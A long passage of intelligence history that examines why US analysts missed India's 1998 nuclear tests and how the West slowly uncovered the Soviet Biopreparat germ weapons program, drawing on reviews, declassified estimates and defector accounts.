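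Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, wrote to Clinton on 2 April. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who dated the letter 3 April, told ABC (1998) that Sharif had warned of a coming Indian test. Pakistan had an interest in turning Washington against India. When a reporter asked Jeremiah about Pakistani warnings, he joked that they had been coming since about 1974. On 6 April Pakistan fired a new missile, the Ghauri, which Indian analysts believed could carry a nuclear warhead. Two days later the Indian government made its final decision to test.

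On 13 April, five days after India decided to test, the CIA issued a paper on the new government's problems and prospects. It hardly mentioned nuclear weapons, and where it did, the analysts suggested that a change of policy was not imminent. The Indian magazine Frontline (1998) had meanwhile published a long article on the government's intention to induct nuclear weapons, which it described as a break with the policy India had followed since 1974.

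The analysts had some grounds for their view. To "induct" nuclear weapons means to bring them into service, which India could have done without testing. Shortly before the tests, the head of the BJP's foreign policy cell suggested that India might just declare itself a nuclear power, which seemed the most plausible step at the time, according to Brookings' *Nuclear Weapons and Conflict in South Asia*. BJP leaders also softened their language after the election. A State Department official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *After BJP Election Win, Leaders Soften Line on Nuclear Weapons* thought there might be "nothing new" in Indian policy.

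Indian leaders encouraged this impression. On 10 April Vajpayee set up a task force to begin a national security review, which reassured Americans, who thought such a review could take years in India. Four days later Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, met the new government in New Delhi. Vajpayee told him about the review and said there was no need to worry. The home minister, L. K. Advani, said that the BJP knew the difference between campaign rhetoric and the demands of governing. *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998) reports that after the tests the State Department counted 20 recent high-level contacts in which Indian officials had said they had no immediate plans to test, and that its spokesman accused India of "a campaign of duplicity".

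Some of those officials were probably sincere, which would have made their assurances more convincing. Moynihan said that the people who promised that a review would come first had not known of the decision, and Jeremiah also found some evidence that not all of the leadership knew. But this doesn't excuse Vajpayee, who had approved the tests before he reassured Richardson.

India set off three nuclear explosions at Pokhran on the afternoon of 11 May 1998. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state at the time, describes that morning in Washington in *The Lost Half Century* (Brookings, 2004). The head of the State Department's intelligence bureau learned of the tests from her deputy, who had learned of them from CNN. She told Talbott, who phoned the deputy director of the CIA for details and found that he had not yet heard about them. India announced two more tests on 13 May, which foreign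 seismic stations did not register.

### How India hid the preparations

*Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) gives the most detailed American description of the concealment. The crews at Pokhran worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking places at dawn, so that successive photographs looked alike. They hung camouflage netting over the shafts and covered the cables with sand and desert plants. They used code words on the radio, and called one shaft "White House". Scientists left home in small groups under false identities, supposedly to attend conferences, and traveled to other cities first. At the site, they wore army fatigues to look like the soldiers who maintained it. The government did not tell even senior cabinet ministers.

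Clark takes some of this from press reports of May 1998 and the code words from a 2018 article about a feature film on the tests, so the more dramatic details deserve some caution. But American officials confirmed the main point at once, and one told Gertz, in *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise*, that the Indians had gone out of their way to avoid detection at a site the Americans were watching fairly regularly.

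Geospatial World reports that satellites photographed Pokhran only once every 6 to 24 hours, and that the Indian scientists knew when. The schedule was not hard to learn, because satellites seldom change their orbits, which uses up fuel, and hobbyists publish their observations of them. India also ran its own imaging satellites, so it had a good idea of what a camera in space could see. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told members of Congress that India had chosen a season of frequent sandstorms. A press report reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists (1998) adds that tire tracks soon disappear in the desert, and that activity is hard to pick out with infrared sensors when the ground is as hot as 50 degrees Celsius.

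India's program was also homegrown, and Jeremiah said this had made parts of it difficult to observe. Stalin's engineers had ordered calcium from a German factory full of informants, but India bought much less abroad, so foreign services had fewer sales to trace.

Despite India's concealment, a satellite recorded signs of the coming tests some hours beforehand (six, according to the EurAsian Times). It was Sunday night in Washington, and Diamond reports that none of the imagery analysts responsible for India were on alert, because earlier pictures had shown nothing unusual. An alert analyst could have given a few hours' notice. That would have spared the CIA some embarrassment, but it was probably too little time to organize a protest, which had taken the Americans days in 1995.

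### The missiles at Chandipur

According to a popular story, India also used a diversion. In the weeks before the tests, it supposedly moved heavy equipment to its missile range at Chandipur, on the east coast more than a thousand miles from Pokhran. In this account, India was preparing to fire the Trishul, a small anti-aircraft missile, but added enough equipment to make the Americans expect a test of the Agni, a ballistic missile that interested them much more. American satellites then concentrated on Chandipur, so the scientists at Pokhran finished their work unobserved. Clark accepts the story and treats the diversion as the final step in the deception. Krishnan and Jose (1998), in *Feint and jab*, told much the same story nine days after the first tests.

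When a reporter raised it, Jeremiah said he "wouldn't give too much credence" to it. Although he might have preferred not to admit that his colleagues had fallen for a trick, he had just freely conceded several other failures, and unlike the journalists, he had been able to see the satellite images.

The sources for the diversion story are weak. Clark's account of the equipment at Chandipur relies on an Indian newspaper report from 15 May 1998, when India was celebrating and its officials had reason to make themselves look clever. Krishnan and Jose name no official who planned the diversion, and they give two incompatible descriptions of how spy satellites orbit. The satellites also kept photographing Pokhran, contrary to the story. They took pictures there that nobody looked at in time, including those from the last few hours before the tests.

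Indian officials may well have staged something at Chandipur, and it may have taken up some of the analysts' time. Several American officials told Fair that India's missiles had seemed more urgent than its bomb, because India was already testing and producing missiles. But they had held that view for years, so any staging at Chandipur did not create it.

### The Jeremiah review

Tenet gave Jeremiah, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ten days to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah presented his conclusions to the press on 2 June 1998.

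He began with mirror-imaging. Intelligence analysts and policymakers had assumed that the BJP would behave like a Western party, which makes promises in its platform and reconsiders them once in office. They could not see why India would give up the economic benefits of good relations with the United States. But the BJP was "dead serious". Its previous government had lasted only 13 days and it now led a coalition of 14 parties, so it wanted to act while it could. Fair's interviews support his account. As late as 1999, one American official still could not understand why India had risked everything Washington was promising it.

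Mirror-imaging only partly explains the failure, because India's record alone also suggested restraint. Prime ministers had approached a test in 1982 or 1983, 1995, 1996 and 1997 and had drawn back every time. Jeremiah acknowledged that some CIA analysts would say they had considered other possibilities and reached the same answer they had for a decade. Their mistake was to treat the four occasions as alike. In 1996 Vajpayee had ordered tests almost as soon as he took office and had held back only because he was about to lose it. In 1998 he won his confidence vote, so his 1996 order was probably the best evidence available that spring of what he would do.

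Fair gives another reason why the past was a poor guide. Indian officials believed that the test ban treaty would become much harder to defy after a conference planned for September 1999, so waiting was becoming riskier. The Americans she interviewed had known that India was worried about the conference, but all of them played the worry down. She thinks that even a government without the BJP might have tested. If she is right, analysts who fully understood the BJP could still have missed the growing pressure to test.

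Jeremiah also found that the agencies had too few people to examine everything American satellites collected, and he said that much of it ended up unseen "on the cutting room floor". One analyst was regularly assigned to the Indian test site. For his review, Jeremiah put ten analysts and three support staff on the problem for about five days, and they began to find things that might have suggested a test was coming. But they already knew when and where it had happened. Jeremiah cautioned that there had been similar activity at Pokhran throughout the 1990s, so it was hard to tell how unusual the last few days before the test were. The review shows that the agencies had not examined all their evidence, but ten analysts might still have failed to give warning in April.

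He blamed the thin coverage on competition for attention. Countries that the United States called rogue states, and any place where American troops were deployed, got all the attention they needed and sometimes more, and India got what was left. He wanted the most serious issues in other countries to compete on more equal terms, and he wanted someone to have the authority to direct all the agencies' collection at one problem. Much of this repeated the 1974 post-mortem, including the point about unread photographs.

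Jeremiah also recommended bringing in outside experts whenever a country went through a change as large as the BJP's victory. They probably would not have helped in this case. Best quotes a respected scholar of India, Marshall Bouton, who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* after the election that the BJP was unlikely to antagonize the United States by going openly nuclear. Jeremiah had asked several other governments, and they had not foreseen the tests either. His suggestion of asking some analysts to argue the contrary case seems more promising, since the manifesto and the events of 1996 would have given them plenty of evidence.

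When a reporter asked how far the episode was an American failure and how far an Indian success, Jeremiah said, "About equal." The Federation of American Scientists (1998) had been harsher in May. It argued that Indian concealment could excuse analysts for not seeing the preparations, but not for failing to judge that a test had become much more likely, and that they should have expected India to hide it. This criticism is fair, because a newspaper reader could have reached that judgment without satellites. Tenet said of the tests, "We did not get it right. Period," in *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (Tenet, 1998), and he accepted all the recommendations.

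### Whether a warning would have stopped the tests

Asked at the press conference whether good intelligence could have averted the tests, Jeremiah said that in his personal opinion it could not. Many of the officials Fair interviewed agreed, because they thought the United States had too little to offer India or threaten it with. As early as January 1972, the US embassy in New Delhi saw nothing outsiders could do to influence Indian nuclear policy. In December 1995 a government scientist warned that if Rao had really decided to test, Washington alone lacked the leverage to reverse the decision.

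Pakistan soon provided a partial check on this view. The Americans knew far more about its program than about India's. Thomas Simons, then ambassador in Islamabad, recalled in an interview for ADST, an oral history archive, that they had known almost to the day how long Pakistan would need to get ready. Clinton telephoned Sharif repeatedly, and his administration offered to lift sanctions and resume aid, but Pakistan still tested on 28 May. The cases differ because Sharif was responding to a test by his country's main enemy, and India was not. Still, the Americans had the kind of warning about Pakistan that they had lacked about India, and they failed to prevent the test.

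A warning could still have been useful even if it didn't stop India. Fair found that no one in the agencies she contacted had ever worked out what to do if India tested, or how to keep Pakistan from following. The administration had to put together its offer to Sharif after India's tests, and Simons delivered a copy on the morning of 28 May, as Pakistan's leaders were meeting to decide. Simons believed they had probably made up their minds already, perhaps at a heated meeting in Lahore a week earlier. If the Americans had known in April what Vajpayee had decided, they could have had the offer ready on the day India tested. Nobody can say whether Sharif would have accepted it, but he would have seen it before the pressure on him peaked.

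### The cost of the 1995 démarche

Clark argues that the Americans lost their chance of warning in 1998 by showing Varma the photograph in 1995, because the Indians learned from it which signs analysts looked for and hid those signs three years later. The evidence gives this some support. The Americans had noticed cables, trucks and crowds of people in 1995, and in 1998 the Indians buried the cables, put the vehicles back in place each morning and disguised the scientists as soldiers.

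But India could have worked out much of this for itself. It had its own satellites, and the report in The New York Times had made it public that the Americans were watching Pokhran from space. The Indians had also kept their preparations secret in 1974, before anyone showed them a photograph. And in the spring of 1996, a few months after the démarche, American intelligence again noticed that Pokhran was busier than usual. If the photograph had revealed everything the Americans looked for, India should have been able to hide this activity, although Vajpayee's scientists may have been too rushed to hide their work properly.

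The démarche may have done more harm by appearing to succeed. Some of Fair's interviewees said that after 1995 the United States had grown confident in its mix of threats and incentives and believed it had already dissuaded India. Richelson also thinks the earlier retreats may have helped convince analysts that India would not test. If Rao had never intended to test, the Americans were wrong to credit their pressure with stopping him.

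Jeremiah said that the United States "probably did suffer a little bit" from the disclosures, and that intelligence has no value if it stays inside a building. He seems right on both points. In December 1995 nobody in Washington could be sure what Rao would do, and staying silent to protect the satellites' secrets would have meant giving up the chance to influence him. Wisner might have managed without the photograph. Jeremiah hinted at this when he remarked that one need not show every hole card, but Clark says the Indians had demanded to know why the Americans suspected a test.

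The more avoidable mistake was still relying mainly on satellites in 1998. India knew by then what the Americans looked for, so the United States needed other indicators and sources. Porter Goss, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said the CIA had too few human sources in India who might have warned of the tests. Jeremiah would not discuss India specifically but called American human intelligence "seriously limited" everywhere.

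## Biopreparat: a Soviet germ weapons program under civilian cover

The Soviet germ weapons program was much harder to observe than the Indian desert site that American analysts knew to watch in 1998. From the early 1970s it occupied dozens of laboratories and factories, many of which also made medicines or veterinary products. Western intelligence services suspected that the program existed, and by 1985 some American analysts had a fair idea of how it would work in a war. But the services did not learn how large it was until the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain in October 1989.

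### The decision and the treaty

Soviet scientists had worked on germ weapons for the Red Army since 1928, but by the late 1960s the generals had a large nuclear arsenal and were losing interest. The United States gave up its own germ weapons in November 1969. Britain, which had already ended its program without announcing it, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators then removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in 1975 with no means of checking compliance.

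At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the work that the treaty would outlaw. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a politically well-connected biochemist, and three colleagues had proposed it, telling the leadership that molecular genetics could succeed where older methods of breeding microbes had failed. A presentation from CISSM, the University of Maryland center where Leitenberg works, attributes their motive to competition for research money. Soviet genetics had not recovered from Trofim Lysenko, who had denied that genes existed and suppressed the field with the help of the secret police. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that biologists chose to "play the military card" to revive it. The Defense Ministry was unenthusiastic and partly carried on with its older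 methods.

In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviet military was skeptical of germ weapons because their effects were slow and unpredictable, and that Soviet leaders would be very reluctant to use them first. Amy Smithson, who has visited 16 of the Soviet facilities and interviewed more than 100 of their scientists, calls this far off the mark in her November 2025 study, *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. But she also writes that Soviet commanders did think less of germ weapons in the late 1960s, until Ovchinnikov changed their leaders' minds. The CIA may have read the generals fairly well in 1969 and been wrong two years later because some biologists wanted laboratories, a motive that an analyst would be unlikely to list as a warning sign.

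Historians know less about the Soviet decision than about the treaty. Zilinskas says the officers who ran the program have spoken of it only to deny it, and that the scientists in its civilian part learned what they knew about high-level decisions from military colleagues.

### A civilian organization that the army ran

In 1972 the Soviet government set up a secret council to supervise the new work, and in 1973 it founded Biopreparat to carry out much of it. Biopreparat was officially part of the civilian drug and microbiology industry, but the Defense Ministry's 15th Directorate paid for it and supplied most of its staff, and a general ran it. *Nuclear Blindness* (Christopher Davis, 1999) estimates that civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of activity at any site.

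The army also kept its own institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk. Parts of the agriculture and health ministries and of the Academy of Sciences did related research. At least seven or eight plants stood ready to switch to making weapons if a major war seemed near. Leitenberg writes that together they could have started making thousands of tons within a year of an order. These plants reduced the Soviet Union's need for large stockpiles that a foreign intelligence service might find.

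Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the whole program. Davis gives 52 for Biopreparat alone, but some of those were workshops and garages. The staff estimates in the table also differ. The middle row is what Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, told Western researchers, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

| Source | Whole program | Biopreparat | Defense Ministry institutes |
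|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | at least 65,000 (sum of the next two figures) | at least 50,000 | 15,000 |
| Issues in Science and Technology | about 70,000 | about 40,000 | 15,000 |
| Smithson | about 65,000 | roughly 30,000 | 15,000 |

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, also gives 65,000, including support staff. Much of the disagreement is about whom to count at Biopreparat. Smithson's figure covers only the employees who took part in the weapons program, and by Alibek's account only about 9,000 of the 40,000 were scientists and engineers. The agreement on the total is weaker evidence than it looks, because Smithson's numbers also come largely from Alibek. Even a much lower figure would still mean a very big organization. The Manhattan Project was larger at its peak, but Biopreparat lasted for nearly two decades.

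### Cover stories for the staff

Biopreparat's managers deceived most of their own employees. CISSM describes a system of "legends", or cover stories. The open legend, for neighbors and the public, was that an institute did civilian research. The closed legend, for most of the staff, was that it secretly worked on defenses against germ weapons, which the treaty allowed. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the purpose was to attack. At Vector, the program's large virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance.

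Many others guessed the program's purpose. New recruits noticed the guards around nearby buildings and found it odd that they could not talk about their work with scientists in the next laboratory. Igor Domaradski, a senior geneticist in the program, remarked that only someone with his mother's milk still on his lips could have failed to understand. But it was dangerous to voice such guesses, since the KGB kept two departments in every institute. Its officers told the scientists in briefings that the Americans were secretly doing the same thing. They never offered evidence, although American double agents had for a time fed Moscow the same false story.

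The system also gave some protection against spies. A foreign service that recruited an ordinary Biopreparat scientist might well have heard the closed legend from someone who believed it, and would then have reported that the research was defensive and legal. To learn more, it had to recruit one of the few people at the top of an institute, and the KGB let only a handful of them travel abroad.

### The island in the Aral Sea

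Western analysts had known for decades about one important site, Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. German intelligence files captured at the end of the Second World War identified it as a Soviet germ weapons test site. Aerial photographs from 1957 showed towers, a few buildings and military security. But in 1965, according to Smithson, American analysts declined to call it a germ weapons site. The test grids looked small and ill-defined beside those at American proving grounds, there was no good airstrip, and people lived on another island three miles away.

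These were reasons for Americans not to test germ weapons there. But the island was the main Soviet site for open-air tests, and a 1971 test there caused a smallpox outbreak in the port of Aralsk. As with the calcium that the Soviets used in place of magnesium, the analysts had good evidence but compared it with the wrong model. As late as 1986, the Defense Intelligence Agency called the island only a "candidate" test site.

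### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The first news reached the West in October, through a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with contacts among Soviet émigrés. American documents published in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) show that CIA analysts that month knew of a suspected germ weapons institute in the city but thought the evidence too thin to connect it with the deaths. They added that it would be surprising if the Soviets were working with a germ for which they had no effective vaccine or antidote.

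More detailed reports followed early in 1980. The analysts then went back to satellite photographs and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military installation called Compound 19, and signs that the defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had visited the city. The United States had held this evidence for most of a year, but nobody had had a reason to look for it.

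In March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee, a committee of American intelligence agencies, concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons program at the Sverdlovsk facility. Its *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* argued that the accident had released more than any peaceful work would require, and that Soviet authorities usually announced natural epidemics but had kept quiet about this one. The State Department dissented in part. It accepted that the accident had involved weapons stocks, but did not think there was enough evidence of current production.

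The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime campaigner against germ weapons, to examine the evidence, and he was not convinced. Deaths had continued for nearly two months, which seemed too long for a single cloud of spores. The analysts therefore supposed that some people had breathed in spores at once and that others had later eaten meat from contaminated cattle. Meselson doubted the sources because the reports, mostly second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors, described no intestinal cases. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk that spring had also noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present their version in the United States, and called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax. A year later he told a Senate hearing that the evidence favored it.

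The dispute ended only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Meselson could lead a team to the city, in 1992 and 1993. Autopsy slides showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Researchers had also rediscovered studies from the 1950s in which inhaled anthrax took weeks to appear, so inhalation could explain the later cases without a second wave from meat. The most persuasive evidence was a map in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994), which showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line. The zone lay parallel to the wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would not have produced that pattern.

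The intelligence agencies had therefore been right about the source but wrong about much else. The Defense Intelligence Agency's public booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) said that a pressurized system had probably exploded and cited reports of 1,000 or more cases. According to people from the Soviet program, maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter.

Nobody has settled how much escaped. Meselson's team estimated a gram at most, Smithson gives about 100 grams, and the booklet gave up to 10 kilograms. The amount mattered because only a tiny leak could have come from legal defensive research. It matters less now because Boris Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told President Bush in 1992 that the accident had happened at a germ weapons installation.

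Meselson's skepticism was reasonable in 1980, when he had only rumors and second-hand reports to judge. By 1988 he was relying on autopsy data that Soviet officials had chosen to show him. The intelligence analysts gave more weight to how the authorities had behaved. Soldiers had put up roadblocks and sprayed rooftops from aircraft, which did not fit an outbreak caused by bad meat.

### What analysts had worked out by 1986

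American assessments in the mid-1980s were better than the later surprise would suggest. The CIA's *New Directions in Soviet BCW Agent Development and Their Implications* (1984), a formal estimate on biological and chemical weapons, judged that the Soviets had added genetic engineering to their older weapons research over the previous decade. It warned that the new program would not need recognizable factories or storage sites. Even on-site inspectors might not find forbidden work in time, it said, so much would depend on establishing what the Soviets intended.

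The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), a joint memorandum from several agencies, was more specific. It cited reports that secret research institutes across the country would develop the weapons, hold small samples, and, when the time came, send them to chosen civilian plants, which could probably convert to weapons production within days or weeks. Biopreparat's reserve plants were supposed to work in much the same way. The analysts also doubted that the new types of weapon were available in large quantities yet. They were right. Leitenberg reports that the Soviet stockpile still held only older, unmodified strains in 1990.

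Yet the declassified parts of the memorandum do not name Biopreparat. In an annex on civilian biotechnology, the analysts described Ovchinnikov as the head of a council that coordinated research at more than 200 institutions, but the public text does not connect him with weapons. Much of the memorandum is still secret, so the analysts may have known more. Smithson, citing the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, says other American reports of the 1980s identified the program's supervisory council and at least seven military facilities.

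The public booklet of 1986 gave a more misleading picture of the organization. It said that the Defense Ministry had established the production sites and controlled them. Its section on organization was mostly about the army's Chemical Troops, who trained soldiers to survive on a contaminated battlefield, and did not mention Biopreparat. The omission may have been meant to protect sources, but a reader would have looked for germ weapons mainly at military sites.

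The analysts suspected the program's main purpose and its use of civilian factories, but they had firm evidence for much less, mainly the military facility at Sverdlovsk. They seem to have missed that the program employed tens of thousands of people, most of them in a single organization. Wampler and Blanton conclude that the American accusations of the 1980s, which critics at the time thought exaggerated, had understated the problem.

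Many officials did not believe even the accurate parts of the estimates. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, later said the estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they had gone beyond the evidence too often. The best-known example was "yellow rain", a toxin that the Reagan administration accused Soviet allies of spraying in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, eventually found the charge unsubstantiated. Analysts cited yellow rain as established fact in both the 1984 estimate and the 1985 memorandum. Both documents therefore contained a largely correct account of a hidden program alongside a claim that skeptical officials had good reason to doubt.

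### Why the scale stayed hidden

A germ weapons factory looks much like any other factory from above. Smithson writes that at Stepnogorsk, a huge Biopreparat plant in Kazakhstan, an analyst could have spotted the storage bunkers in a photograph but could not have told what was inside the other buildings by looking at them. Analysts also had to search a country of more than eight million square miles.

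The equipment did not reveal the program either. Unlike the very pure calcium from Bitterfeld, fermentation tanks have many ordinary uses, and the Soviet Union had an enormous civilian demand for them. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Soviet industry for growing animal feed from microbes was the largest in the world and made over a million tons a year. The government had also declared biotechnology a national priority in 1974, partly to improve farming and medicine. Foreign analysts who saw money, scientists and imported equipment going into biology therefore had an innocent explanation that was true but incomplete. The CIA noticed that Western technology was central to Soviet progress in the field, but could not tell from this which laboratories received it.

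The Soviets could also test germ weapons outdoors on a remote island without producing anything that an instrument in Alaska or Japan could pick up, unlike the nuclear test whose dust American planes had collected in September 1949. The nearest thing to a detectable event was the accident at Sverdlovsk. Even then, the West learned of it from émigrés after six months, and scientists argued over it for more than a decade.

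Human sources could have filled some of these gaps, but no senior member of the program defected before 1989.

Davis adds another explanation, which he calls "nuclear blindness". He argues Western governments came to believe that only the size of the explosion mattered. After the United States gave up its germ weapons, specialists retired or moved to other work, agencies closed their intelligence desks on the subject, and budgets shrank. Many officials also concluded from Nixon's decision, wrongly, that germ weapons did not work well. In 1979, even after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, a senior British official described the threat as nebulous.

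Davis's argument fits the 1970s, when the program was expanding and few people were looking for it. Smithson supports him on one important point, that British and American officials assumed a country with nuclear weapons would do without germ weapons. The argument fits Washington in the 1980s less well, because American agencies wrote repeatedly about Soviet germ weapons after 1980 and the Reagan administration regularly criticized Moscow over them. By then the Americans lacked evidence and credibility more than attention. The early neglect may have contributed to both problems, since a service that has lost its experts in a field is more likely to misread a case like yellow rain.

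### A defector and a quiet protest

On 6 October 1989 a delegation from the American National Academy of Sciences (1989) met Soviet colleagues at the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow to discuss the control of biological weapons. Ovchinnikov had led the institute until his death the year before. The next day the Americans visited a military medical institute in Leningrad. Later that month Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in the same city, defected to Britain.

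Pasechnik told the British that Biopreparat was a vast weapons organization and that its scientists were using genetic engineering. Analysts had suspected the genetic engineering for years, but now they had a witness who had run one of the main research institutes and could describe the system around it. His account also ended the assumption that nuclear powers had no use for germ weapons.

The British shared what he said with the Americans, and neither government made it public. President Bush did not raise the subject when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta in early December. Soviet officials already expected questions. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) summarizes the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, which show how Soviet officials prepared. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West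 that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having had such weapons. Within a day the Foreign Ministry withdrew the passage, calling it "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint démarche in Moscow, saying they knew of a large secret program. (Leitenberg puts this in mid-March, but the Soviet official who received them took notes dated in May.) The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a selective and partly false letter about the program. When Alibek brought the Foreign Ministry a written reply to the démarche, Viktor Karpov, a deputy minister, said he knew that "none of what is written here is true". The story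 comes from Alibek's memoirs, but it agrees with the documents from January, in which Karpov tried to be slightly more open and then retreated.

Three days after the démarche, the American secretary of state, James Baker, raised the matter with his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, as they drove to a monastery in Zagorsk, a town that also housed one of the army's germ weapons institutes. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true but would check. In July officials gathered in Zaikov's office to write his answer, and on 1 August he told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." He hinted in his memoirs that he had lied.

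Gorbachev also denied it, flatly and at several summit meetings, according to The Spectator (1993). How much he knew before 1990 is less clear. Leitenberg says that Politburo documents prove he knew of the illegal program, and that the Politburo had been discussing it since November 1986, when it considered destroying the stockpile and keeping everything else. Smithson, relying on Alibek, writes that Gorbachev approved a five-year plan for new weapons in the winter of 1987. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role unclear until Zaikov's letter. But on all of these accounts, he knew enough by 15 May 1990 to make his later denials false.

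Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which Western leaders and officials privately pressed the Soviets to close the program. CISSM's account suggests why they went no further. Gorbachev was facing German reunification, food shortages and the possible breakup of his country, and neither London nor Washington wanted to weaken him. His generals, who were lying to him about parts of the program, probably could have resisted an order to close it. Western governments now had the evidence they had lacked for two decades, but they considered other business with Moscow more urgent.

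### Inspections, a confession and closed doors

The first British and American visits to Biopreparat sites took place in January 1991, after long negotiations. The hosts had learned cover stories and hidden whatever they could move, but the visitors still saw chambers for testing explosive dispersal, buildings hardened against attack, and much stronger safety containment than the work the scientists described required. They left more suspicious than they had arrived. The analysts of 1984 had been right that an inspector could not easily prove a violation, but perhaps too pessimistic about what an expert could infer from a building that did not fit its stated purpose.

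Soviet specialists made a return visit to the United States in December 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved while they were there. Their superiors then asked Alibek and others to write reports that would help persuade Yeltsin, now the president of Russia, to continue the program and keep hiding it. Yeltsin did the opposite, at least in public. He told Bush early in 1992 that the American accusations were true, and on 11 April he issued a decree committing Russia to the treaty. But he did not remove the generals who had advised him to continue the program. In May he admitted in an interview, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush."

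Alibek defected to the United States that autumn. He knew far more about the whole program than Pasechnik, including the military's plans for using the weapons. The Americans did not make full use of his knowledge at first. According to Smithson, an army scientist dismissed part of what he said about genetic engineering as "sheer fantasy", and other officials were more interested in counting weapons. They began to accept his account only after a veteran of the old American program joined the interviews. Sergei Popov, another leading scientist from the Soviet program, said that American intelligence waited eight years after his arrival to question him and then barely asked about his own research.

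Some of Alibek's claims deserve doubt. The CIA and the Defense Department thought he exaggerated how much the Soviets had produced or could produce, and Leitenberg found no evidence for the intercontinental missile warheads he described. But American visitors to Stepnogorsk in 1995 found an astonishingly large plant, which lends some support to his claims about production capacity. Specialists had to check a source's claims before anyone could rely on them, as with the spies' reports from Los Alamos, and in this case they started late.

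In September 1992, after further defections, Britain and the United States pressed Russia into signing the Trilateral Statement. Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty and that the offensive program had lasted until March 1992. It also promised access to the Defense Ministry's sites. Western experts visited more Biopreparat and agricultural facilities over the next two years, but they never got into the military sites.

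Russian negotiators blocked visits to military sites mostly by asking for more talks. The agreement provided for visits in both directions, which the British had originally opposed. The Russians insisted on settling definitions and detailed rules before anyone could enter a military site, and they demanded access to American military medical laboratories abroad. When Russian diplomats agreed to something, the Defense Ministry overruled them. The talks ended in 1996. By then, Leitenberg writes, Yeltsin had stopped involving himself in the matter despite President Clinton's repeated appeals. Smithson partly blames the American and British governments for never applying enough political or economic pressure.

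The civilian part of the program shrank more from lack of money than from the inspections. Vector lost about 3,500 employees between the late 1980s and 1994, and the large bacterial institute at Obolensk lost 54 percent of its staff between 1990 and 1996. American and European aid programs then paid for civilian research at the former Biopreparat sites, which also gave Western scientists regular access to the sites. The three main military institutes, at Kirov, Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk) and Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk), did not take part and stayed closed.

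### Signs in the way the work was organized

Smithson argues that because buildings and equipment reveal so little, intelligence services should study how a suspected program is organized and how its staff are treated. Her account of the Soviet program includes many possible signs. Civilian ministries had separate directorates for secret work, and a nominally civilian drug organization drew its staff and money from the army. The KGB guarded it and special courts handled its legal affairs. Talented biologists got good pay and access to special shops, but they could not talk to colleagues down the corridor, and very few could travel.

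She also suggests asking people whom intelligence services rarely consult, such as safety experts and equipment installers, who visit biological laboratories all over the world and know what an ordinary one looks like. Researchers who attend conferences in their field may notice who is absent. After he left, Popov observed that his former colleagues were publishing only a few poor papers, which he took as a sign that the old secrecy had returned. Flerov had made a similar inference from American journals in 1942.

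Smithson's evidence for these signs comes from two programs known to have been real, the Soviet and the Iraqi. Without a comparison with innocent institutes, it cannot show how many of those would also have looked suspicious. In the Soviet Union a great many would have, because closed cities, police informers and travel bans were common throughout its military science. An analyst could have concluded from most of these signs only that an institute did secret work of some kind. The army's control of Biopreparat's budget and appointments was stronger evidence, because a maker of medicines had no obvious need for it, but it was visible mainly to insiders. Smithson's own summary of how the West confirmed the Soviet program lists defectors, inspections and the later aid programs.

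### What officials say about Russia now

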